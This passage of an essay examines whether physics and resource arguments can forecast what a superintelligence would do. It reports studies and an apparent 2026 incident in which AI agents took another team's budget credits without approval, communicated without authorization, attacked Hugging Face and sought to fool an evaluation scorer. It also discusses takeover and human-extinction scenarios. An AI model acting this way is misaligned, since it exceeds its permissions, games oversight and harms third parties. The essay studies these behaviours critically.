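Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by giving agents realistic office tasks. In one, the agent has to keep a team's service from slowing down, but the team's cloud computing budget is too small. It can scale the service back or request more money, but it can also take credits from another team without approval. Other tasks give it a reason to interfere with shutdown controls or use an account it isn't supposed to use. The prompts never suggest these shortcuts.

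They tested ten models on seven tasks, under eight conditions, three times each. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The results under six of the conditions, with 210 runs each, show what made a difference:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route works | 4 |
| The same, but the task is critical | 4 |
| The rules are vague | 14 |
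| The rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| The rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route is blocked | 37 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is the study's clearest evidence that the models chose the shortcut as a means to an end. They had permission in both conditions and mostly took the shortcut only when it helped. Raising the stakes made no difference, but this is hard to interpret because the official route still worked, so the models had little need for a shortcut. The study didn't test high stakes with a blocked route.

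The models differed widely. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. When the official route in the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both faced the same task and the same scarcity, so a forecaster would have needed to know which model was doing the work.

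The shortcuts don't show that any model had a lasting goal of its own. In most cases the agent tried the official route first and looked for a way around it only after getting stuck. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking skills. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) report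 their findings.

About 1,200 agents found an unauthorized way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents that started this mostly had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. Within hours, they found a general way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without solving the task. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. OpenAI wasn't actually checking transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

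Someone could have foreseen some of this from the theory of instrumental convergence alone. Access, information and tools are useful for almost any task, and the agents collected all three. METR used an AI system to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. For 66 of them, the system identified an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Someone could also have foreseen that agents with impossible tasks would look for a way around them, as the models in the office tests did.

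The theory wouldn't have predicted the agents' interest in the scorer, which 97 of the 100 showed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find the agents stealing answers. Learning about the scorer makes sense as a way to pass the test, but to predict this, a forecaster would have had to know that the agents cared about passing and what they believed about the scoring. One of those beliefs was false, and nobody could have derived it from scarcity or from the agents' intelligence. Developers who train agents with automated scores had a better chance of guessing that their agents would take an interest in the scorer, but they would have been predicting from the agents' design, the first of Bostrom's three routes.

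The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves is harder to explain. Some ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent may sacrifice itself if others will carry on with its goal, but these agents had separate tasks, so helping the group often did nothing for their own. Some reasoned that they had almost no chance of passing anyway, so they had little to lose. Others said they wanted to help their peers, and METR did not notice agents free-riding on others' work.

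A commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler explanation: the system was trying very hard to complete the task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do that. This fits most of what happened, but not the agents that gave up a large remaining budget so that others could learn something.

The agents' ethical limits were also uneven. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Yet when one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. They would have sent the email from a system that agents had already broken into. A few agents considered alerting humans, but none did. This behavior is hard to describe as the pursuit of a single goal, and a forecaster who assumed either ruthless efficiency or ordinary scruples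 would have been partly wrong.

METR's account has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and they didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully. They studied agents that had joined the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

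### From present models to a superintelligence

Test results can be a poor guide to how even the next model will behave. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in the office tests, which Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues published in May 2026. Two months later, agents running its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the Hugging Face attack, although Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to them. The office tests were very different from ExploitGym, and the agents in July could influence one another.

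Small samples can also miss rare behavior. If runs are independent, finding no cases in 168 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 2%, or about 180 cases in 10,000 runs. A few agents may be enough to recruit the rest if they all share a message board.

A superintelligence would, by definition, have to be somewhat coherent. To outperform the best people on a year-long project, it would have to keep its errors from piling up over the year. It might still make random mistakes, but it would have to catch most of the serious ones. The agents on the message board did some of this for one another by repeating experiments and correcting bad predictions. If the trend that Hägele and colleagues found in long tasks continued unchecked, we would have reason to doubt that these methods could produce a superintelligence, rather than to expect an incoherent one.

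An agent can be consistent within a project without having one set of goals across projects. A good barrister may prosecute a burglar in March and defend one in April. In each case, we can predict that she will look for evidence and prepare her witnesses, but she isn't collecting evidence for a purpose beyond the trial. A superintelligence could likewise be extremely effective at each task and have no further aim. We can predict that it would keep acquiring resources indefinitely only if it has goals that outlast the task.

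People disagree about which kind of goal the Hugging Face agents had. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* accepts that they seem to have focused on a single task rather than a long-term agenda, but argues that systems like this could still be dangerous. The message board shows one way that could happen. The agent that started it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct the work of hundreds of others. The search for a way to fool the scorer therefore continued after many of the agents working on it had stopped running, even though each may have cared only about its own test and its peers.

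## What happened when physics was used to predict advanced civilisations?

No superintelligence exists on Earth to test these forecasts against. But many planets are at least a billion years older than ours, and if a civilisation on one of them built a superintelligence long ago, telescopes might detect signs of what it has done. Astronomers and philosophers have used physics to predict those signs, and several teams have looked for them.

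### Every reachable galaxy for six hours of sunlight

Nearly all of a star's light escapes into empty space. An agent that could use more energy would therefore have a reason to collect it, first at home and then at other stars. Bostrom predicted a wave of colonisation in 1998, and Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what one might cost. Their plan has four stages:

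1. Engineers build a machine that can copy itself from raw materials. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it weighs 30 grams, including the AI that runs it. An acorn can weigh a gram and still build an oak.
2. These machines take Mercury apart. A square kilometer of solar panels powers the first mining, the metal becomes more solar collectors, and those power more mining. Each round takes five years, but growth is exponential, so the planet is gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four.
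3. The collectors orbit the Sun as a Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, and turn a third of its output into usable power.
4. Electromagnetic launchers fire probes straight at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a copying machine and a way to slow down on arrival.

The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, so faster probes can reach more of them. The last two columns show how long the whole swarm would have to power the launches, first with the 30-gram machine and then with a 500-ton one based on a 1980 design.

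| Speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for slowing down | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g | Launch time, 500 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Even 11,400 years is very short compared with a galaxy's history, so the conclusion holds even if the machine isn't tiny. The amount of dust in space matters much more. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe, and Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the farthest galaxies. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it from 31 to 31^10, or roughly 800 trillion, unless the probes had shields. Dust would be much less dangerous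 to slower probes.

If humans could one day send probes to other galaxies, other civilisations could have done so already. Armstrong and Sandberg count 2.6 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now. This makes the Fermi paradox harder to explain. The paradox is that we see no aliens, even though they seem to have had so many places and so much time to arise.

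Physics shows only that expansion is possible and would take few resources. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that somebody would want to expand, because a civilisation contains many groups and only one needs a reason. Some groups might want to spread and others to escape. Rulers who wanted neither might send "police probes" everywhere to stop them, and a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might still occupy them before a rival did. This argument applies instrumental convergence to whole civilisations, so it needs the same premises about goals. It also doesn't imply that we would notice the expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg think a careful civilisation could take over the Milky Way from a single enclosed star.

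### Why a large energy user should glow

The energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat, and anything that kept absorbing starlight without giving off energy would get hotter and hotter. Astronomers write the balance for a swarm as

α + ε = γ + ν′

where α is the share of the starlight that it absorbs, ε is energy from other sources, γ is waste heat, and ν′ is energy that leaves in some other form, such as a radio beam. All four are fractions of the stars' total output. If ε and ν′ are small, the waste heat equals the starlight absorbed. The equation assumes a steady state, so a civilisation that stored energy or beamed it away could be darker than this.

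A swarm at around 300 K would glow in the mid-infrared, at wavelengths near 10 micrometers. A galaxy full of such swarms would look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. Astronomers like this prediction because it requires almost no knowledge of what the civilisation does with the energy, though it assumes that the civilisation uses a great deal of it.

### Searching galaxies

Griffith and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, searched about 100,000 objects, mostly galaxies, that NASA's WISE telescope had mapped in the infrared. The project, known as G-HAT, found some galaxies that were unusually bright in the infrared but no clear sign of a civilisation. Because interstellar dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off as heat, the survey could rule out only civilisations that captured more than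 about 50% to 80% of their galaxy's starlight.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) improved on this in the fifth paper of the series, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*. They modeled the stars, gas, dust and central black hole of each of 129 nearby galaxies from its brightness at 24 wavelengths. They used the visible and ultraviolet light to work out how much heat the stars and dust should produce, then looked for heat beyond that. To test the method, they added simulated swarms of different sizes to the data, for a total of 1,419 cases including those with no swarm. In galaxies that form few new stars, they could detect a swarm that absorbed only 4% to 5% of the light.

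The light from each of the 129 galaxies could be explained without a swarm. From this, Curtis and colleagues infer with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain warm swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight.

Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, surveyed about 20,000 galaxies and reported upper limits on waste heat of 1.7% to 2.9% of the starlight. Curtis and colleagues object that these figures come from comparing a typical galaxy in the sample with the Milky Way's brightness, not from measuring each galaxy. The survey also excluded galaxies whose infrared colors resemble those of active black holes or bursts of star formation, and this might have excluded galaxies full of Dyson swarms, which could look similar.

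### Seven strange stars

Surveys of whole galaxies would miss a civilisation that had enclosed only one star. *Project Hephaistos – II* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and found seven that gave off more infrared light than expected. All were red dwarfs, which are small and dim, and the excess made up about 7% to 17% of each star's output. Warm dust around young stars can produce such an excess, but these stars showed no obvious signs of youth.

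Explanations for the candidates emerged one at a time. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds, so a distant galaxy almost directly behind a star can look like part of it. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) reports a distant galaxy with an active black hole about five arcseconds from candidate G, found using sharp radio images. Such galaxies can be wrapped in hot dust, which makes them bright in the infrared but very faint in visible light.

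By 2026 the project had three more candidates. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the infrared light from the other nine was centered on the star. It found strong evidence of a background object for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, marginal evidence for E, F, H and J, and no obvious sign for D and I. *Project Hephaistos – IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) then reported observations of D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope, which produces much sharper images. Each star had a galaxy about one arcsecond away that supplied the extra infrared light. Candidate D had passed the earlier check, so passing it is only weak evidence that candidate I is anything special.

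Suazo and colleagues had considered background galaxies and thought they could explain only a few of the cases. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million have a bright enough galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives between two and three chance alignments. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may be in that group only because a galaxy behind them supplied the light. The same rate applied to all five million stars gives about 60. That figure is too high, because other checks would have removed many of those cases, but it shows how a search for the few strangest objects among millions will tend to pick up coincidences.

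### The same physics, opposite forecasts

Other people have started from the physics of computing and predicted that advanced civilisations would be hard to see. Even the temperature of a swarm depends on what its builders want. A swarm with radius R and temperature T radiates a power of

L = 4πR²σT⁴

where σ is a constant. To get rid of the Sun's whole output at 300 K, it would need a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 K, each joule could erase ten times as many bits, but the swarm would need 10,000 times the surface area. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that builders short of construction material would accept warm waste heat, while builders who cared about the total energy available over cosmic time would run much colder. The colder heat would be at longer wavelengths than most searches have covered.

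The futurist John Smart goes further in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). He predicts that advanced civilisations everywhere will withdraw into ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers and end up in something like a black hole. In a later summary in Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he adds that these black-hole-like places might let civilisations meet and compare what they have learned. We might still see brief broadcasts or modest engineering from young civilisations. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), Smart calls civilisations that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures", which he expects to be very rare.

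Physics supports part of this. Signals take less time to cross a smaller computer, so an agent that needs fast computation has a reason to build densely. But a dense computer still needs fuel, and an agent with an open-ended goal could build many of them or collect distant matter to fuel one. Smart's claim that every civilisation will withdraw relies on an analogy with biology, in which civilisations mature as reliably as embryos do, and doesn't follow from the physics of computing.

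### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that advanced civilisations are asleep. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. The calculation uses Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 for each erased bit:

1. The coldest surroundings widely available today are the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, at about 2.7 K. At that temperature, one joule can erase at most 3.9 × 10^22 bits.
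2. Even reversible computers must erase some bits to correct errors.
3. The background radiation cools as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years the temperature levels off at 2.7 × 10^−30 K, because an expanding universe like ours has a faint radiation of its own.
4. One joule can then erase 3.9 × 10^52 bits, which is 10^30 times as many as today.
5. So a civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible, and doesn't mind when, should gather its resources and wait.

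On these figures, the energy in the Earth's mass would eventually power about 100 times as much computing as the energy in the whole observable universe could power now. A real civilisation would gain less than the full factor of 10^30 because it would warm its own surroundings and, at the final temperature, would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure.

Step 5 contains the premise about goals. A civilisation that valued conversation among its present members, or feared that something would destroy its stores, might not wait. Sandberg and colleagues also recognise that a single impatient civilisation could undermine the explanation if its activity were visible across the sky. They suggest that sleeping civilisations would leave machines to stop others from using up the resources.

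This forecast can be tested, because a civilisation saving matter for later should try not to lose any. A typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass in its lifetime, but collisions between galaxies could cause much larger losses if the civilisation values dark matter. It would then have good reason to move whole galaxies out of each other's way, which would be very conspicuous. Astronomers see nothing of the kind, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers nearby must have more local interests or care less about total mass.

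### The rebuttal

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that step 5 doesn't follow even for a civilisation that cares only about computing. Bennett is the physicist behind reversible computing, and Hanson is the economist from the 1998 debate.

Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to push an erased bit's disorder into surroundings at temperature T. Sandberg and colleagues assumed the disorder must go into the background radiation, so they thought a colder background would lower the energy needed. But the universe is full of other things that can still take in disorder, such as any two objects at different temperatures.

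Suppose a civilisation has two identical metal blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An engine running on the difference in temperature can power the erasing of bits and put their disorder into the cold block. It can continue until both blocks reach 250 K. The number of bits it can erase depends on how much the blocks' entropy has risen by then:

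bits = 1,000 × ln(250² / (400 × 100)) / (k ln 2) ≈ 4.7 × 10^25

The formula doesn't include the temperature of the background radiation, so waiting a trillion years for the universe to cool would not improve the result. A civilisation could discard its entropy now, in unused reservoirs that already exist.

Once everything a civilisation owned had reached the same temperature, it would have to use the background radiation, and it would then benefit from waiting for that to cool. But Bennett and colleagues show that it could delay that point by enclosing some of the radiation in a large box and using it as another cold block. They conclude that waiting makes sense only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the temperature differences in it. Until then, the same physics gives it a reason to expand. They admit that their model of the background radiation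 is crude and that a better one might undermine both sides' conclusions.

| Forecast | What the civilisation is supposed to want | What we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | More energy and matter for almost any purpose | Waste heat from many stars, unless it hides |
| Contraction | The densest and most efficient computing | Very little, except from young civilisations |
| Waiting | The most computing over all time | Very little heat, but perhaps efforts to save matter |

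The dispute over waiting was largely about physics, and the rebuttal is strong enough that a forecaster shouldn't rely on the 10^30 figure. But correcting the physics doesn't settle the other disagreements in the table, because they concern what civilisations want.

### What an empty sky can tell us

The surveys limit how common visible civilisations are, but this depends on two unknown numbers. Let f be the share of galaxies that contain a civilisation able to capture a quarter of the starlight, and b the share of those civilisations that do it. If the 129 galaxies are typical, the result of Curtis and colleagues means that

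f × b < 0.026

If half of all galaxies had such a civilisation, at most about 5% of those civilisations would capture that much light, and the forecast of large-scale expansion would be badly wrong. If one galaxy in a hundred had one, all of them could capture that much without contradicting the survey. The survey can't show which case we are in, because finding no waste heat is just as likely if nobody is there as if every galaxy had a civilisation that used little energy.

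The argument that one expansionist group is enough has some force when there are many independent civilisations. If 1,000 of them each had a 1% chance of expanding visibly, the chance that none would do so is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. So if we thought there were thousands of capable civilisations within view but saw none expanding, we should doubt that each was free to choose and had even a small tendency to expand. But we would have to estimate their number from something other than physics, such as biology, and they might not be independent if the first one controls the rest.

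### Civilisations that arrive soon after their light

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) propose that expansion could be common even though the sky looks empty. They assume that life must pass through several very unlikely steps before it produces a civilisation. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all grows roughly as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most civilisations should then appear far in the future, around long-lived stars. The forum post *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox* describes an argument of this kind that puts us in the first 1% of civilisations like ours.

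Hanson and colleagues argue that humanity appeared early because expanding civilisations fill space and prevent new ones from arising there. Any civilisation like ours therefore has to appear before they reach its region. They estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe.

We might not see expanding civilisations because they travel almost as fast as their light. Suppose one starts a billion light-years away and expands at 80% of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, its first light takes a billion years to reach us and the civilisation takes 1.25 billion. For the first four fifths of those 1.25 billion years, we would see an ordinary patch of sky. At 99% of the speed of light, this fraction rises to 99%.

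The model shows that the sky could look empty even if civilisations were expanding widely. But Hanson and colleagues assume that some civilisations expand, and they infer the high speed partly from the fact that we don't see any, so the empty sky can't also count as evidence for the model. Our early arrival may also have a simpler explanation, such as small, long-lived stars being poor places for advanced life. A confirmed Dyson swarm would show that at least one civilisation collects energy on a large scale. Another survey that found nothing would be consistent with the model, with Smart's hypothesis and with our being alone.

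## Can resource constraints tell us what would happen to humans?

Yudkowsky and Soares think we can largely work out what a superintelligence would do to humans from what humans need to stay alive. They expect it to kill everyone, without hating anyone, by putting the matter and energy we depend on to other uses. As Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

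### Death as a side effect

*The Problem*, from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, describes three ways a superintelligence might endanger people. The superintelligence might take air, water, farmland and even human bodies as raw materials. It might get rid of people because they could build a rival. Or its factories might multiply so fast that their heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable within months. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares adds that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people could not survive most transformations because they tolerate only a narrow range of conditions.

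The argument combines different kinds of premise:

| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| People need food, water, air and a narrow range of temperatures | Physical |
| Industry and computing on a huge scale use up matter and energy and give off heat | Physical |
| The system can always do a little better, by its own standards, with more resources | Goals |
| It places no value on human survival and has no other reason to keep people alive | Goals |
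| It can take what it wants, and nobody can stop it | Power |

Enough waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*' "Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?" defends a scenario in which machines boil the oceans by using them as coolant, calling it the authors' best guess at what is physically possible. But a superintelligence could put its computers in space, so we can't infer from physics alone that it would overheat the Earth.

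The premise that a superintelligence would always want more resources amounts to the claim that its goals are open-ended. Yudkowsky defends this partly by predicting that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model started a new copy of the program and made it print the answer. The test shows persistence at a task, which companies do reward, but a persistent system may still have no aim beyond the task.

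### The price of sunlight

A common objection is that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky responds by calculating how much energy machines would give up if they surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but let the Earth have its usual light.

At the Earth's distance d, about 150 million km, sunlight has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth has a radius r of 6,370 km and blocks a disk with an area of πr². Its share of the light is

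πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods company LVMH, is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune at random in gifts of that size, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

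The figure covers only the light that reaches the Earth, and the gap in the collectors might have to be larger. The Sun is a disk rather than a point, so collectors at Mercury's distance would have to leave about 1.3 × 10^−5 of their sphere open for the whole disk to be visible from the Earth. That is roughly 30,000 times the share of sunlight that reaches the Earth, though collectors farther out could catch the light that missed us.

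Either way, the calculation shows only that an agent won't give up even a small amount of resources without a reason, which leaves open whether a superintelligence would have one. Yudkowsky says much the same about Arnault, who could spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10^−15 of the Sun's output. A superintelligence that wanted to keep us alive could do so even with far fewer resources than the solar system has.

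Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI, as in his model with Benson-Tilsen, would take energy from the living things on Earth as well as from the Sun, provided this yielded more energy than it used. He recalls, without having checked, that burning a square meter of plants and animals gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as collectors completely surrounding the Sun would gather in half a millisecond.

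### What if it cared a little?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares in a comment on that post. He guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Even a slight wish to keep people alive would outweigh a gain that small.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people alive would set the AI back mainly by delaying its industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

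Something leaving now at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. The expansion of the universe shrinks that distance by about one light-year each year. The number of reachable galaxies is roughly proportional to the cube of the distance, so a year's delay would put about 3 / (16.5 billion), or 1.8 × 10^−10, of them out of reach. A month's delay would lose about 1.5 × 10^−11.

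The result assumes a patient agent. An agent that valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.4% from the same month's delay, nearly 300 million times as much. *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* also notes that an impatient AI could lose a lot by sparing the Earth, but suggests that it could build quickly with material from the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids, where gravity is weaker.

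Both sides accept the physics. Greenblatt agrees that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die. Soares says his post is only about a completely indifferent AI. They disagree about how likely such indifference is.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in and many other things. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, and he sees several ways it might come to care a little about the civilization that created it. This is a good reply to the point about Arnault's random gifts, because developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for helping people, which makes a system more likely to care about humans than about a random item among trillions.

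Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about us, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting its goals entirely right. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but suspects that it would then build an improved imitation of us. For example, a system rewarded in training for pleasing people might prefer simulated people who were always pleased.

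Someone who cares only slightly about a species can be content to preserve a few of its members. When cars and tractors replaced horses, people kept some because they liked them, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about three million by 1960. Greenblatt warns that an AI with only a slight concern for people might destroy the natural world and keep people in a shelter, or preserve them only as computer simulations.

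A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives a numerical example of an AI that spares people but gives them little else. Suppose it loses one point for each person it kills, gains ten for each star it lets humans have, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would then lose it as many points as losing eight million stars. It would therefore accept a large delay to keep everyone alive, but it would never give humans a star it could use itself.

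Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, while the same commenter says 10% to 15% at most. After allowing for other causes of death, Greenblatt estimates that if AIs take over, there is a 25% chance of human extinction, and he expects about half of all living people to die. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene, though their figure, unlike Greenblatt's, also factors in the chance that AIs take over at all. None of these estimates comes from physics, and no experiment has measured how much a superintelligence would care about us.

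### Could somebody else pay?

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it expected a reward. Christiano and Greenblatt suggest that the reward might come from aliens who did care, if the AI one day met them. Soares accepts that an AI might record people's brains and sell the records to aliens, but he doesn't count this as leaving us alone.

Christiano also suggests that people could promise to run simulations in which AIs wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and to reward the AIs that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. A related argument for cooperating with distant strangers has seemed like mumbo-jumbo to Soares when he has looked at it closely.

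These ideas could matter even if they are unlikely to be true, because sparing humans would take such a small share of the AI's resources. A one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth a thousandth of everything the AI could own would justify using a billionth of it to spare us. The same arithmetic applies to unlikely reasons for killing us, such as a one-in-a-million chance that humans would later do the AI comparable damage. A forecaster therefore can't ignore considerations that would normally be negligible, and has no reliable way to estimate them.

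### Why gains from trade may not feed anyone

Another hope is that people could support themselves by trading with a superintelligence. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes ten hotdogs in six hours and 15 buns in four, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

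A country has a comparative advantage in hotdogs if it gives up fewer buns to make each one than its trading partner does. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this idea to AI. Humans have limited time and AI systems have limited computing power, so there should be some work that isn't worth using scarce computing power on, even if AI could do it better.

But Ricardo's result doesn't guarantee that the gains from trade will be enough to live on. Growing one person's food takes roughly 2,000 square meters of cropland. A solar farm on the same land would average about 20 kilowatts, enough to run about a dozen Nvidia H100 chips with their servers and cooling. If the chips' work is worth more than the person's, the chips' owner can outbid her for the land. She may still have a comparative advantage and be able to sell her work, but her pay won't buy enough food.

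*On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no law of economics ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above a given level. The economist Noah Smith has argued that comparative advantage could keep people employed, but according to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he also notes that full employment could break down if people had to compete with AI for a scarce resource such as energy.

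*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that machines are unlikely to replace human workers as they replaced horses, because people and AIs are far from perfect substitutes and can specialize. It concedes that this is "not a mathematical deduction". People who owned AI companies or land could also live on the income from those assets without working, but they would depend on the machines, or whoever controlled the machines, to respect their property.

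Ricardo's result also takes it for granted that neither side can simply seize what the other has. Let g be what a superintelligence would gain from trading with people, v the value to it of the resources they live on, and c the cost of taking them. Looking only at its own gain, it will prefer trade if

g > v − c

If people are easy to overpower, c is small, and they have to be worth more to a superintelligence as trading partners than their land, sunlight and bodies are worth as materials. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Americas, where native peoples' labor was not necessarily worth more than their land to Europeans. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could turn the same matter into a better trading partner.

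### Could we live side by side?

In 1998 Nielsen suggested that humans and machines might not compete for the same resources. Many species share a forest because they eat different things. Computers need neither food nor oxygen, and oxygen corrodes metal. A solar panel in orbit near the Earth also receives several times as much sunlight over a day as one on the ground. Machines that could operate in space would therefore have good reasons to go there.

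However, humans and a superintelligence could live in different places and still need the same resources. Solar collectors near Mercury would never come within 70 million km of a person but could still leave the Earth in darkness. A superintelligence would probably begin on Earth, where the power stations and factories already are. Its machines here would need electricity, metals and land, as people do, and would add heat to the atmosphere.

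Separate niches would therefore protect people best if the machines needed little, or if they left the Earth early and did not block its sunlight. A system with a goal that could be fully met might meet these conditions without caring about us. A system with an open-ended goal would still have a use for the Earth's matter and energy, so moving into space would only delay its decision about whether to take them.

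### Rivals, and systems that still need us

A superintelligence could lose far more by sparing people if it has a rival. Suppose two superintelligences each double their industry every month. If one stops growing for a month to protect people, it will end up with half as much industry as the other. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their industry, the one that stopped will get a third instead of a half. Without a rival, it would lose only about 1.5 × 10^−11 of what it would otherwise get from the same delay.

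Christiano thinks conflict of this kind is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. The rivals would do better to agree to wait, because each would then keep its half. But each would have to be able to check that the other was waiting.

More systems make it more likely that at least one cares about people, but also that at least one wants to expand immediately. One system that builds quickly could be enough to overheat the planet, so a system that cares about people can help only if it can stop the others or compensate them for waiting.

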